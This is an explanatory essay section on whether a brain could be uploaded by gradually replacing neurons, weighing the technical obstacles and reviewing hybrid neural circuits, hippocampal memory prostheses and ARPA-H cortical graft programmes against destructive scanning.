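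If the hand worked down through 100 millimetres of brain in half-millimetre layers, there would be 200 layers with an average of 430 million neurons each. Every press of the button would test all the neurons in a layer at once. In *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure*, Strout (1994) called the procedure a neat idea whose complications "boggle the mind". One complication is that magnetic resonance is too coarse to show synapses in living tissue. Another is that many cortical neurons have branches spanning a millimetre or more, so a half-millimetre layer would cut through them. The program would then have to imitate the top of a cell whose lower part was still alive.

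In 1995, Strout described a neuron-by-neuron procedure that avoids cutting cells in half. As in Chalmers's version, billions of microscopic machines each learn to predict one neuron's behavior, then kill the neuron and take over its role.

The machines would have to work in parallel. At one neuron per second, replacing all 86 billion would take 2,700 years, so finishing in one year would mean replacing 2,700 neurons every second. Chalmers's example of replacing 1% of a brain each month still comes to about 330 neurons a second. A patient with a button could not approve each replacement, so nearly all the checks would have to be automatic.

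### Reaching the whole cell

Strout's objection, that a machine smaller than a cell could not reach all of a neuron's inputs and outputs, applies here too. To replace the neuron, the machine would have to grow to the neuron's size and shape, and Strout thought it was unclear how anyone could do this.

Engineers have made probes with about the same size, shape and flexibility as a neuron, according to Harvard University's *A welcome stranger*. But the probes imitate only a round cell body with a long tail, and a replacement neuron would also need contacts at thousands of synapses. The alternative is to divide the work among thousands of devices per neuron, as the synaptobot proposal does.

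Chalmers's idea of moving only the processing to a computer would answer most of Strout's objection, but the branches left behind would still need the cell body, which makes most of their proteins. An axon cut off from the cell body breaks down within days. Surgeons would therefore have to keep the cell body alive, even though a computer now determined when the neuron fired. This could still be useful as a temporary stage, because a neuron needs living branches only while it has living neighbours. Once all its neighbours are artificial, a data link can replace the branches.

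### What a recording can miss

Even a device that reaches the whole cell has to record more than the spikes sent down the axon. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, notes that a neuron's branches can produce local spikes that release neurotransmitter nearby but rarely affect the cell body or axon. A device at the start of the axon would miss that output. Cao also argues that changes inside the neuron should count as part of its output, because they alter how it responds later.

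Identifying a neuron's inputs is hard without a sensor at every synapse. *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (2025) shows how to choose the set of recorded neurons that best predicts another neuron's activity. For one neuron, a model using the 100 best predictors captured correlations that a model using 100 random neurons missed. But a good predictor may not be connected to the neuron. Two neurons may fire together because a third drives both, and a model that treats one as the other's input will fail when the third behaves differently.

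Fitting the model can be quick. *Learning Biophysical Models of Large-Scale Multineuronal Data to Enable Precise Neurostimulation* (2026) fitted models with realistic ion channels to a few minutes of recordings from the retina. The models predicted with 90.6% accuracy how the cells would respond to new patterns of electrical stimulation, which could save hours of testing. But different combinations of channels, cell shapes and electrode positions can fit the same recording. A wrong combination does no harm as long as it gives the right output, but its output may become wrong when the cell receives an unfamiliar input or when learning changes one of the channels.

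Unfamiliar inputs are unavoidable. Suppose a neuron has 2,000 synapses, each receives one spike a second at random, and spikes interact if they arrive in the same 5-millisecond window. The chance that a given synapse is active in a given window is 0.005, and there are 200 windows in a second. The average wait for a particular combination is then:

Two synapses: 1 ÷ (200 × 0.005²) = 200 seconds

Three synapses: 1 ÷ (200 × 0.005³) = 40,000 seconds, or 11 hours

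Four synapses: 1 ÷ (200 × 0.005⁴) = 8 million seconds, or three months

Real inputs are not random, so some combinations of synapses are active together far more often than chance would predict, and others hardly ever. But it may take dozens of synapses to make a neuron fire, and no recording could cover every possible group. The model has to predict the neuron's response to most groups from general principles of how neurons work, so gradual replacement depends on much of the same neuroscience as destructive scanning.

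The person may not recall some memories during the recording. The synapses that store them probably still carry spikes in daily life, because a neuron can take part in many memories, so the devices could measure each synapse. But the devices might never record the pattern of inputs that brings back a particular summer from childhood. If the model responds to that pattern incorrectly, nobody will find out until the person tries to remember that summer.

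Some synapses are silent because they have too few of the receptors that normally pass on a signal. *Filopodia are a structural substrate for silent synapses in adult neocortex* (Vardalaki, Chung and Harnett, 2022) reports many of them in adult mice, on thin protrusions called filopodia. MIT News puts them at about 30% of the synapses in the mouse cortex and describes them as inactive until the brain recruits them for new memories. According to *Learning with filopodia and spines* (2024), they can produce a response only if the receiving neuron is already partly active, but some begin to look like ordinary synapses within minutes of being strengthened. A replacement neuron that left them out might behave correctly at first but learn poorly.

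The number of silent synapses is uncertain. *Isochronic development of cortical synapses in primates and mice* (2023) used electron microscopy on adult mouse visual cortex and reported only 0.005 filopodia per micrometre of branch, compared with 0.69 synapses. However, it counted a protrusion as a filopodium only if it had no synaptic structure. That would exclude many of the silent synapses that Vardalaki and colleagues described, so the two results are less contradictory than they look.

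Devices could stimulate a neuron's synapses instead of waiting for the right inputs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the best way to measure a synapse is still patch clamping, in which an experimenter seals a glass pipette onto a cell. Paired recordings or optogenetic stimulation can then show how likely the synapse is to release neurotransmitter and how rapid use changes the synapse. But stimulation can also change the synapse being tested. Filopodia grow stronger under stimulation too weak to strengthen mature synapses, so a careless test could create connections that the person's experience never made.

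A structural scan would also help, because it can show inactive synapses. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) proposes using machine learning to infer how each synapse behaves from images of its molecules. Modellers now tend to assume, usually wrongly, that ion channels are spread evenly over a neuron. The method is meant for scanned tissue, though, so gradual replacement would need devices that could identify the same molecules in a living cell.

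### Testing the model before it takes over

Once the model is ready, it can run for days or months on the cell's own inputs without affecting the brain. Hwang, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *ReplaceNet*, did something similar with recordings from cultured neurons. Their chip predicted the spikes of one part of the culture within 22 microseconds and adjusted its connections while it ran, but it did not take over from the living cells. Cultured neurons also have unusual mixtures of receptors, as Cao points out, so success in a dish may not carry over to a brain.

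The model does not have to match every spike. Like Sandberg and Bostrom, Chalmers would accept errors that stay within the original neuron's noise. Godfrey-Smith (2023) replies in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* that a neuron's activity also changes how it responds later, so comparing single responses misses differences that build up over time.

A month-long trial could address this if the engineers fitted the model only once, let its own update rules change its synapses, and then checked whether it still matched the cell. If they refitted it every day, a good match would show only that the fitting worked.

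These trials cannot show what happens when the model's output affects its own inputs. Neurons form loops, so a mistaken spike can travel through other cells and return as a changed input a few milliseconds later. During the trials, the living neuron still controls the loop, so the model receives the inputs that a correct response would have produced, even when its own response is wrong. The override is the first test of the whole loop, and it requires blocking the living cell's output so that its neighbours don't receive two sets of signals.

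Moravec's button is a weak test on its own. Pressing it for a few seconds could reveal a flash of light or a twitch, but not trouble forming memories overnight. The patient also knows when the simulation is on. A better test would have the computer switch the simulation on and off at random, without telling the patient, while outside observers measured speech, movement and memory. The simulation would have to stay on for weeks to test slow learning.

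### Chemicals, timing and learning

A replacement neuron must not only calculate the right response but also deliver it to living cells. It could stimulate a receiving neuron electrically, but current spreads to neighbouring cells and does not reproduce everything a neurotransmitter does at its receptors. Releasing the neurotransmitter itself would be more faithful, but the device would need a supply of it and a way to recycle it. For signals passing from living cells to a device, *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* describes a 2020 experiment by Keene and colleagues that joined an electronic device directly to dopamine-producing cells. The cells' dopamine changed the strength of the connection, as it can at a living synapse.

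The replacement would also have to handle signals that travel outside synapses. Godfrey-Smith quotes the philosopher Ned Block, who points out that gap junctions let through many types of molecule. Cao also mentions signals from glia and nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through tissue. Neurons cannot survive without glia, so the glia would have to stay at least until surgeons had replaced all the neurons that relied on them.

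The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta concludes that a perfect equivalent of a neuron would have to be more like a duplicate than an electronic chip. That may be true of a perfect equivalent, but *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* argues that a duplicate needs only the causal powers relevant to its purpose, as an artificial heart does. Gradual replacement is still difficult because the relevant powers include keeping the neighbouring cells healthy and helping them learn. Many of these functions become unnecessary once the neighbours are artificial, since the computer can then calculate a chemical's effects without releasing any.

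An artificial neuron would also have to send its signals at the right time, because whether a synapse strengthens or weakens can depend on which of its two neurons fires first. If the artificial neuron were a few milliseconds late, it might weaken synapses that the original would have strengthened, even though every signal arrived. Signals that arrived early would also cause errors, so an electronic link, which is almost instantaneous, would have to add the delay of the axon it replaced. In a slow axon, a signal travelling at one metre per second takes 10 milliseconds to cover a centimetre. Moravec's simulation likewise runs at the old brain's speed until the transfer is complete.

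Finally, the artificial neuron has to keep learning. When it shares a synapse with a living neuron, both sides of the synapse can change. The device has to reproduce the changes a living neuron would make on its side and respond to any chemical signals the living side sends back. If its update rules are slightly wrong, its living neighbours will adjust to the errors.

### Counting the connections between living and artificial cells

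The amount of this work depends on the order in which surgeons replace the neurons. Suppose they have replaced a fraction f of them, chosen at random. A synapse has an artificial sender with probability f and a living receiver with probability 1 − f. If the brain has S synapses, the number on which an artificial neuron must drive a living one is:

S × f × (1 − f)

The same number run in the opposite direction, from living neurons to artificial ones that must read them. With the 170 trillion synapses that *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* uses, this gives:

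| Neurons replaced | Artificial to living | Living to artificial | Artificial to artificial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 0.02 trillion |
| 10% | 15 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.7 trillion |
| 50% | 42.5 trillion | 42.5 trillion | 42.5 trillion |
| 90% | 15 trillion | 15 trillion | 138 trillion |

Halfway through the replacement, half of the brain's synapses join a living neuron to an artificial one. A living synapse releases a few thousand molecules of neurotransmitter at a time. If artificial neurons released 5,000 molecules once a second at each of 42.5 trillion synapses, they would use about 4.5 grams of glutamate a day, so they would need to recycle it, as living synapses do.

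Nearly every synapse would temporarily connect an artificial neuron to a living one, unless surgeons replaced both of its neurons at the same moment. Over the whole procedure, the devices would have to drive about 85 trillion synapses and read another 85 trillion.

A single device can read a living neuron's spikes and send them to all the artificial neurons that need them, which then calculate what their synapses would have done. When half the neurons have been replaced, this takes 43 billion reading devices instead of 42.5 trillion. Driving living neurons could also take only one device per replaced neuron if surgeons kept the replaced neuron's axon alive. The device would make the axon fire, and the axon's natural synapses would pass the signal on. Without the axon, something would have to act at each synapse separately.

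Surgeons could also reduce the count by replacing one compact region at a time. Synapses between two living neurons or two artificial ones need no special connection, so only those that cross the edge of the replaced region count. As an illustration, suppose that 90% of synapses join neurons about a millimetre apart and the other 10% join neurons scattered across the whole brain. Halfway through, a flat boundary of 10,000 square millimetres separates the artificial half from the living half. With 126 million local synapses per cubic millimetre, the number in each direction is:

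Local: 126 million × 1 mm × ¼ × 10,000 mm² ≈ 0.3 trillion

Long-range: 17 trillion × ½ × ½ ≈ 4.3 trillion

The factor of ¼ allows for local connections running in all directions. The total is about 4.6 trillion, a ninth of the number for random replacement. Almost all of that total comes from long-range synapses, so the reduction depends on how common they are. If half of all synapses were long-range, the total would be about 21 trillion, only a twofold reduction.

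Replacing whole regions has its own drawbacks. If surgeons replace scattered neurons, the living cells around a faulty one may compensate for it. A faulty region has no living cells inside it to compensate, so the patient could suddenly lose speech or the control of breathing. The override also has to switch millions of neurons together, which makes it harder to find which of them caused a problem. Smaller regions would limit the damage from any one mistake, but they would have more boundary in total.

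The extreme version of the same idea removes the boundary between living and artificial neurons inside the brain. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, imagine one device for every neuron. Each device monitors its neuron and builds a model of it, and then a master switch makes all the devices take over at once. The fraction f jumps from 0 to 1, so no artificial neuron has to work with a living one, except where the brain connects to the body. Wiley and Koene use the case for a philosophical argument and set aside whether it is practical. As a medical procedure, it would lose the main safety advantage of gradual replacement, because the first full test of the models would involve the entire brain.

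### Errors that show and errors that stay hidden

Some errors would show quickly by causing seizures, and it may take few faulty neurons to cause them. In *Threshold of somatic mosaicism leading to brain dysfunction with focal epilepsy*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2024) introduced a harmful mutation into about 1,000 to 40,000 neurons per mouse. About 8,000 to 9,000 mutant neurons, less than 0.1% of the cells in the affected half of the cortex, were enough to trigger seizures. Mice with more mutant neurons tended to have more frequent seizures.

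If the absolute number matters, one bad replacement in 10 million could be enough to cause seizures in a human brain, provided the bad ones were close together. If the proportion matters, it would take several million bad replacements in each half of the cortex. The mouse study can't show which is right. It probably overstates the danger of an ordinary fault, because mutations like the one it used change neurons drastically. According to *Targeted interneuron ablation in an mTORopathy model*, the affected neurons' cell bodies triple in size, their branches spread and they can become more excitable. Kim and colleagues also introduced the mutation before birth, so the brain developed around the abnormal cells. An artificial neuron that stopped working would be less likely to start a seizure than one that fired too much.

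A small error can still have a large effect if all the artificial neurons share it. Suppose each spike in a circuit leads on average to 0.95 more spikes. One spike from outside then produces a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20 spikes. If every artificial neuron responds 1% too strongly, 0.95 becomes 0.9595 and the total rises to about 25, an increase of 23%. An error of just over 5% would make the activity keep growing until something else stopped it. Errors that vary randomly between neurons are less dangerous because they largely cancel out.

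Chalmers's argument about noise is incomplete because a device may stay within the cell's normal range on every occasion and yet be slightly too high on average. If its synapses grew 0.1% stronger each day than the original's would have, nobody would notice on the first day, but after a year they would be 44% too strong. Godfrey-Smith expects small differences like this to accumulate during gradual replacement, first altering experience a little and then a lot. This is a risk, but it isn't inevitable, since engineers could look for errors that the devices share and correct them.

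The trial period is a good opportunity to detect drift shared by the models. If random variation adds an error of 10% to the comparison between one model and its cell, averaging over a million neurons reduces the error to 0.01%, which is small enough to reveal a shared drift of 0.1%. This works only for properties that the devices measure, and only while the models can still be compared with living cells. Once those cells are gone, nobody can know exactly how the person would have changed without the operation.

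The brain's ability to adapt could hide a fault in an artificial neuron even from careful tests. Neurons adjust their sensitivity to keep their activity within a normal range. If an artificial neuron fires too little, its neighbours may become more sensitive, so the region as a whole looks healthy. Surgeons who then copied the neighbours would copy this compensation too. The fault might not appear until a later replacement failed to make the same adjustments, and by then the neuron that caused it could be one of millions. Engineers would need a record of every cell's earlier behaviour to find it.

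Chalmers argues that a partly uploaded person would not notice any change, but he assumes that each part is a perfect functional copy. If the copies are imperfect, a patient who reports no change may have lost the ability to notice one. Friends' observations, and comparisons with recordings of behaviour and memory tests from before the operation, would be better evidence than the patient's own report.

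### When a step can be reversed

Removing the cell is the clearest point of no return, but going back becomes harder before that.

| Stage | How to go back | What may remain changed |
|---|---|---|
| Recording and comparison | Switch off the devices | Tissue injured by the devices, or synapses altered by test signals |
| Brief override | Return control to the cell | Very little, unless it caused a seizure |
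| Long override with the cell alive | Return control to the cell | Other neurons have adapted to the model |
| Cell removed | Load corrected settings into the artificial neuron | Anything about the original that the devices did not record |

During a long override, the living cell has to keep receiving the signals it would normally get. Otherwise its synapses will not keep up with changes in the rest of the brain, and the cell may no longer work properly with other neurons when it takes over again. The devices would have to keep supplying those signals even after the cell's neighbours had become artificial, so keeping the operation reversible increases the number of connections they have to maintain.

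Moravec's design allows little delay, because the surgeon must remove each layer to reach the one below. If devices were already spread through the brain, the old cells could stay in place for much longer. If surgeons waited a year before removing each region and worked on other regions in the meantime, the wait would add only about a year to the whole procedure. The brain would have to hold and feed both the old cells and the devices during that time, and the devices alone might take up several percent of its volume.

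If engineers discovered a mistake in the update rules after the original neurons had been removed, they could refit every neuron to the original recordings and correct them all together. A sudden correction might disturb living cells that had adapted to the mistake, so introducing it slowly would be safer. But no correction could recover a silent synapse or an unusual response that the devices had never recorded.

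## What partial brain replacement has achieved so far

Researchers have tried some of the seven steps of gradual replacement in small circuits, used electronics to bridge a damaged connection in rats, and grafted new tissue into animals' brains. They have not yet taken a neuron in an intact brain through all seven steps.

These experiments are easy to overinterpret, because restoring a function, replacing tissue and preserving what the tissue had learned are separate achievements. Suppose a stroke destroys the part of a pianist's cortex that controls the left hand. If the pianist practises until neighbouring cortex can control the hand, the function has returned although nobody has replaced any tissue. If surgeons fill the gap with new cortex and the pianist relearns to play, both the tissue and the function have been restored, but what the old tissue had learned, which an upload would also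 have to preserve, is still lost.

### Electronic neurons in a lobster's stomach circuit

The experiments closest to replacing a single neuron used a circuit of 14 neurons that controls how food leaves a lobster's stomach. The circuit can keep firing rhythmically after it is removed and placed in a dish, and researchers know how its neurons are connected.

To join a model neuron to a living one, researchers use a technique called dynamic clamp. An electrode measures the living neuron's voltage, a computer works out how much current a real synapse would pass at that moment, and an electrode injects it. For a chemical synapse, the current is

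I = g × S × (E − V)

Here g is the synapse's maximum strength, S is the fraction of that strength in use, E is the voltage towards which the synapse pulls the receiving neuron, and V is the receiving neuron's present voltage. In *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons*, Pinto, Varona and colleagues set E to −80 millivolts for inhibitory synapses. At that value, a neuron at −50 millivolts gets three times as much inhibitory current as one at −70. An artificial neuron that injects current therefore has to keep measuring the voltage of the cell it drives. If it released real neurotransmitter instead, the cell's own receptors could adjust the current.

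*Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons*, by Renaud-LeMasson, LeMasson and colleagues, describes an experiment from the early 1990s that used dynamic clamp to connect living cells to a model of LP, one of the circuit's neurons. The model used Hodgkin–Huxley equations and updated every 0.7 milliseconds. The team adjusted it until it fired at the same point in each cycle as the living LP neuron, which was still in the circuit. When they then made one of the model's ion currents too strong, the model fired more spikes in each burst. This delayed the next burst of the living neuron it inhibited and slowed the whole cycle, a small example of the feedback problem in gradual replacement.

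That equipment could handle only two living neurons and one model. According to Pinto and colleagues, the same group later built a more detailed model, with three compartments and eight kinds of ion channel, and used it at various times to replace three types of neuron in the circuit. The model reproduced many aspects of the normal rhythm.

A team at the University of California, San Diego, found that a much simpler device could also work (UCSD 1999). The researchers removed crucial neurons from the lobster circuit, which made its rhythm abnormal, and then restored the normal rhythm by connecting an electronic neuron. The electronic neuron's parts cost $7.50, and its behaviour depended on only three variables. The university called this the first time that artificial and living neurons had worked together in a network, but the earlier experiments had already done this.

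The electronic neuron matched living cells less closely than the restored rhythm might suggest. In a later experiment, Pinto and colleagues blocked a living neuron's chemical inputs from the rest of the circuit, then connected it to an improved electronic neuron. The two neurons' bursts lined up, but the individual spikes within the bursts did not. Aligned bursts may be enough to pump food, but they would not be enough at a synapse where learning depends on spike timing.

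The San Diego team planned to replace the circuit's other neurons one at a time, which would have been gradual replacement on a small scale. Even if that had worked, it would have shown only that replacement can preserve an inborn rhythm, not anything a particular lobster had learned.

Researchers have also built hybrid circuits with mammalian neurons. *Trends and Challenges in Neuroengineering* describes how Le Masson and colleagues joined living neurons from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses to the cortex, to model neurons. Inhibitory feedback in the hybrid circuit could cut the cortex off from sensory input, much as happens in sleep. The same review mentions that Nowotny and colleagues used a hybrid circuit with a sea slug neuron to study plasticity that depends on spike timing, and found that this plasticity helped neurons to synchronise. So artificial components can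 take part in some kinds of learning, although neither team was trying to reproduce a particular cell's past.

*Living-Neuron-Based Autogenerator* (Gerasimova, Beltyukova and colleagues, 2023) describes a more recent system that connects an electronic neuron to slices of mouse hippocampus. The combined electrical signal of the living neurons made the electronic neuron oscillate, and its spikes then synchronised with theirs. The electronic neuron was added to the circuit rather than replacing a cell, so there was no original cell whose behaviour it had to match.

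### A prosthesis for forming memories

Since the early 2000s, Theodore Berger, Dong Song, Robert Hampson, Sam Deadwyler and their colleagues have been developing a prosthesis for the hippocampus. It is closer to gradual replacement than most brain implants. A cochlear implant takes its input from the outside world, and an implant that controls a robotic arm sends its output to the outside world. *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* explains that a hippocampal prosthesis has brain signals as both its input and its output, so it must turn one pattern of neural activity into another that the next region can use.

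The prosthesis works on the connection between two parts of the hippocampus, CA3 and CA1. Electrodes record spikes in CA3, a model predicts how CA1 should respond, and other electrodes stimulate CA1 in the predicted pattern. For each CA1 cell, the model adds the effect of incoming spikes, the after-effect of the cell's last spike and random noise, and it predicts a spike when the total crosses a threshold. Researchers fit the model to recordings without mapping the synapses between the two areas.

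The clearest case of a device replacing part of a brain was in rats. The review *Memory Prosthesis* describes an experiment in which researchers chemically damaged the connection between CA3 and CA1, two regions of the hippocampus, in rats that had learned a short-term memory task. In this kind of task, the animal sees one option, waits, and then has to choose a different one. The damaged rats succeeded less than half the time without the prosthesis and more than 90% of the time with it. This is good evidence that a device can replace a connection between two groups of neurons, at least for one well-practised task, but it doesn't show that the device could do the rest of the hippocampus's work.

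The team later stimulated CA1 in monkeys, and then in people with epilepsy who already had electrodes implanted to locate their seizures. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2018), Hampson, Song and colleagues fitted a model to each patient's recordings. Stimulation based on the model improved short-term memory for images by 37% and retention, measured by a later recognition test, by 35%.

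*Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* (Roeder, Riley and colleagues, 2022) reports results from 25 patients from the same pool. In each of 100 to 150 trials, the patient saw an image, waited, and then picked it out from among others. At least 15 minutes later, the patient rated how familiar the images looked. In about a third of the trials, the electrodes stimulated CA1 for four seconds, starting when the image first appeared, in a pattern that the model associated with successful memory. Another third used a random pattern or one meant for a different category of image, and the rest had no stimulation. The table gives the share of images that patients later recognised correctly.

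| Patients | No stimulation | Matching pattern | Random or wrong pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history of head injury (11) | 70.6% | 81.1% | 71.9% |
| Repeated or milder head injuries (7) | 65.1% | 75.4% | 61.8% |
| Serious head injury (7) | 70.6% | 80.5% | 60.2% |

The matching patterns raised recognition by about 10 percentage points in every group, a relative gain of 14 to 16%. That is less than half the gain in the first study, though the figures include results from a second kind of model. The paper's abstract reports that people with brain injuries benefited more, but these pooled results don't show it. Patients with serious head injuries did worse with the wrong pattern than with no stimulation, which suggests that the pattern matters and not just the current, though this group had only seven patients.

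Roeder and colleagues also left out images of buildings, because stimulation from the second model always made memory for them worse. They suspected the category was too broad, since it included both churches and bridges. That may be right, but leaving out the category where the method failed makes the average look better.

The second model could make the prosthesis more specific. It looks for the activity that goes with a category of image, such as animals or vehicles, and produces a stimulation pattern for that category. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024) reported the first successful use of fixed patterns for specific information. But a pattern that helps someone remember pictures of animals is far less specific than a record of a particular dog. Brent Roeder said in Wake Forest University School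 of Medicine's *Neural Prosthetic Device Can Help Humans Restore Memory* (2024) that the method could modify memory significantly but needs much more research.

None of the patients' living tissue was replaced. Stimulation helped the hippocampus while it was storing an image, and the patients later recognised the image without stimulation. If the memory lasted, it was in their own synapses. The rats' prosthesis did take over a damaged connection, but the researchers had to know what normal activity looked like. Roeder and colleagues point out that this is a problem for patients whose memory fails before anyone has recorded its normal activity. Gradual replacement would avoid this because the devices would record each neuron while it was still healthy.

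The field has not come much closer to a permanent replacement since then. Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, warn that people have generalised too much from small groups of patients, and note that direct stimulation of the hippocampus has impaired memory in other studies. They count eight patients treated with the original model, while Roeder and colleagues list 13, but both numbers are small. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, another 2026 review, calls current memory prostheses largely exploratory. Ballon (2026), in *From Alzheimer's to PTSD*, reports that Song now wants to study how memories form in everyday life, and eventually to help people who can't form them.

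### Growing new cortex

Replacement brain parts can be biological as well as electronic. The neuroscientist Jean Hébert has argued for replacing an ageing person's neocortex piece by piece with young tissue, slowly enough for the rest of the brain to start using each piece. This would produce a younger biological brain rather than an upload, but as with uploading, it is unclear whether the person's memories could survive the loss of the original neurons.

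Hébert now manages a programme on part of this problem at ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds ambitious medical research. The programme aims to repair damage from strokes and injuries, not to replace healthy cortex. Its call for proposals, *Functional Repair of Neocortical Tissue (FRONT)* (2025), describes how researchers would turn adult skin or blood cells into stem cells, grow them into tissue like that of a developing cortex, and graft it into the damaged area, where it would mature.

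ARPA-H reports that in earlier graft studies, neurons from transplanted tissue formed working electrical connections with the host brain, including with distant regions, and that the grafts had some of the functional features of normal cortex. But a graft could be alive, well connected and active without doing anything useful for the animal. No graft has yet shown what the agency calls functional replacement, meaning that the new circuits supply information the host can use.

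The programme's test for this is unusually strict:

1. Train large animals on a task that depends on the cortex until they are right more than 90% of the time.
2. Damage that part of the cortex so that they lose more than 80% of their ability.
3. Implant the graft and let it mature.
4. Retrain the animals. They must regain more than 70% of their earlier accuracy and do clearly better than animals without grafts.
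5. Temporarily silence more than half of the graft's neurons. Performance must drop, then recover.

Silencing the graft matters because other parts of the brain might have learned the task instead. If performance drops only while the graft is silent, the graft is probably helping to perform the task. But the animals have to relearn the task, because the new tissue has never been trained. The programme could therefore succeed completely, replacing the tissue and restoring the function, without recovering anything the lost cortex had learned.

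The FRONT program is also at an early stage. ARPA-H's *FRONT program selects performer team* names a group led by the company Sophrosyne Biosciences, and ARPA-H's *Beyond Supportive Therapy* lists strokes in the motor cortex, which controls movement, as the first target. Both pages describe goals and report no results. The behavioural studies are due to finish in the last year of the five-year plan, so the main results are unlikely before about 2030.

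Replacing the whole neocortex would be a much larger job. ARPA-H expects that a graft could start as a disc one millimetre wide and a fifth of a millimetre thick and grow as large as a cubic centimetre. The human neocortex has a volume of roughly 500 cubic centimetres, so replacing it at one full-sized graft a month would take more than 40 years. Surgeons could place several grafts at once, but the patient would then lose more working tissue at a time.

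Replacement of regions outside the neocortex is further behind. Apadula and Shuman, in *ARPA-H's BRAINS Initiative to Advance Functional Brain Tissue Repair*, describe a 2026 call for proposals to grow tissue for these regions. The call requires grafts in animals to have blood vessels within 48 hours and survive for at least 21 days, and the first projects will last only 18 months. An upload or a rejuvenated brain would need these regions because they include the hippocampus and the circuits that control breathing.

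### Slow loss and sudden loss

Hébert's approach relies on the brain's ability to reorganise if it has enough time. A slow-growing tumour can spread through areas that usually control speech or movement while the patient still speaks and moves almost normally. A stroke that destroys a similar area in minutes often causes severe disability. The Fight Aging! blog post *ARPA-H Launches Program to Develop Replacement Brain Tissue* cites slow damage of this kind as evidence that information stored in parts of the brain can move.

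The comparison between strokes and tumours does not fully support that conclusion. Someone who can still speak has kept a function, but other tissue might have learned to support speech through years of daily use, without copying anything from the damaged area. Some neurons inside the tumour may also still be working, and the brain may have stored the same information in more than one place from the start. Strokes and tumours also damage tissue in different ways, so the speed of the damage may not fully explain the difference in outcomes.

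Even so, the comparison is a good reason to replace tissue slowly. A person can keep using a skill while the old tissue still works, and that activity could train the new tissue before the old tissue is gone. ARPA-H expects untrained cortex either to relearn lost functions or to maintain functions that would otherwise decline. A healthy patient would need it to maintain functions.

This kind of training would probably work best for abilities that people use constantly, such as walking and speaking. A memory that someone recalls once in ten years would give the new tissue almost no practice. If that memory were stored only in the replaced neurons, slow replacement might erase it as completely as a stroke would, but without an obvious moment of loss.

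Electronic and biological replacements therefore have nearly opposite weaknesses. A living graft gets its energy from the blood and can exchange the full range of chemical signals with its neighbours, but it starts without the old tissue's memories. An artificial neuron could start with settings copied from the original cell, but engineers would have to build its power supply, chemical connections and learning rules.

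A fairly small change to the ARPA-H test would show whether slow replacement preserves memories. Researchers could teach animals a task and confirm that temporarily silencing a region of cortex stops them from doing it. They would then replace that region in small pieces over many months, without letting the animals practise, and test them before any retraining. If the animals still remembered the task, silencing the new tissue would show whether the memory had moved into it or somewhere else in the brain.

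## Whether gradual replacement is easier than destructive scanning

Both routes have to end with a working model of the same brain. They differ in when engineers collect the information for it and what has to keep working while they collect it.

| Requirement | Destructive scanning | Gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Information needed | Wiring, plus the molecules at each synapse or a reliable way to infer them | Each neuron's inputs, outputs and ways of changing |
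| Resolution | 10 to 20 nanometres throughout the brain | A sensor at or inside every neuron, perhaps at every synapse |
| Neuron models | Inferred from structure and from experiments on other brains | Fitted to each living neuron, with general rules for inputs it never received |
| Real-time operation | Useful but optional | Essential from the first replaced neuron |
| Two-way interface | Only with a body or virtual world, at the end | With living neurons, throughout |
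| Time limits | Minutes to begin preservation after the heart stops, then almost none | The brain changes while the devices learn it |
| Recovery from error | Engineers can correct the model but cannot repeat the scan | Surgeons can return control to a cell until they remove it |
| Safety for a living patient | Only for anything done before preservation | Heat, volume, blood flow, scarring and seizures |

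Slow computation would be a more serious problem for gradual replacement than for destructive scanning. An upload that ran 120 times slower than a real brain, as the 2024 simulation of 86 billion neurons did, would still be an upload, and better chips could speed it up later. An artificial neuron that slow would be useless in a living brain.

Destructive scanning is easier in most rows of the table, but it would still fail if the preserved brain lacked information that the model needs.

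### Sandberg and Bostrom's argument

Sandberg and Bostrom consider gradual replacement unlikely to come first. Their reasoning is brief and amounts to this:

1. Gradual replacement has to scan a living brain that keeps changing.
2. It also has to connect artificial parts to living ones, with a precision finer than a micrometre, while the brain is working.
3. Technology that could do this could also scan a brain by taking it apart.
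4. Gradual replacement is therefore unlikely to be the first way anyone scans a brain for emulation.

They add that it may eventually become the preferred method if non-destructive scanning turns out to be impossible.

A living brain keeps changing, so a map that takes weeks to make is partly out of date by the time it is finished, and the devices would have to keep correcting it. But a living neuron has the advantage that it responds to tests, unlike a preserved one.

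The need for an interface is a more serious disadvantage. If surgeons replaced neurons in random order, about 85 trillion synapses would connect living neurons to artificial ones at the halfway point. Destructive scanning doesn't require any such interface.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that the technology for gradual replacement includes the technology for destructive scanning. If that is right, destructive scanning cannot become possible later than gradual replacement, and it might become possible much earlier by some other means, such as better microscopes.

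### Molecular machines in preserved tissue

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle has worked out how molecular machines might take a preserved brain apart. His proposals come from cryonics, the practice of storing people at very low temperatures after legal death in the hope of reviving them. They depend on molecular manufacturing, a hypothetical technology in which machines build objects by putting atoms or molecules in chosen positions.

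An article of his in the magazine Cryonics (1994) estimates the work needed to examine and repair every protein and lipid (fat) molecule in a frozen brain. It allows 100 seconds for each protein and one second for each lipid, based on how fast living cells build proteins:

(1.2 × 10²¹ proteins × 100 s) + (2 × 10²³ lipids × 1 s) = 3.2 × 10²³ machine-seconds

Finishing in about three years would take 3.2 × 10¹⁵ machines, weighing 5 to 53 grams in total. An upload should need fewer, because its machines would only have to read the molecules, not repair them.

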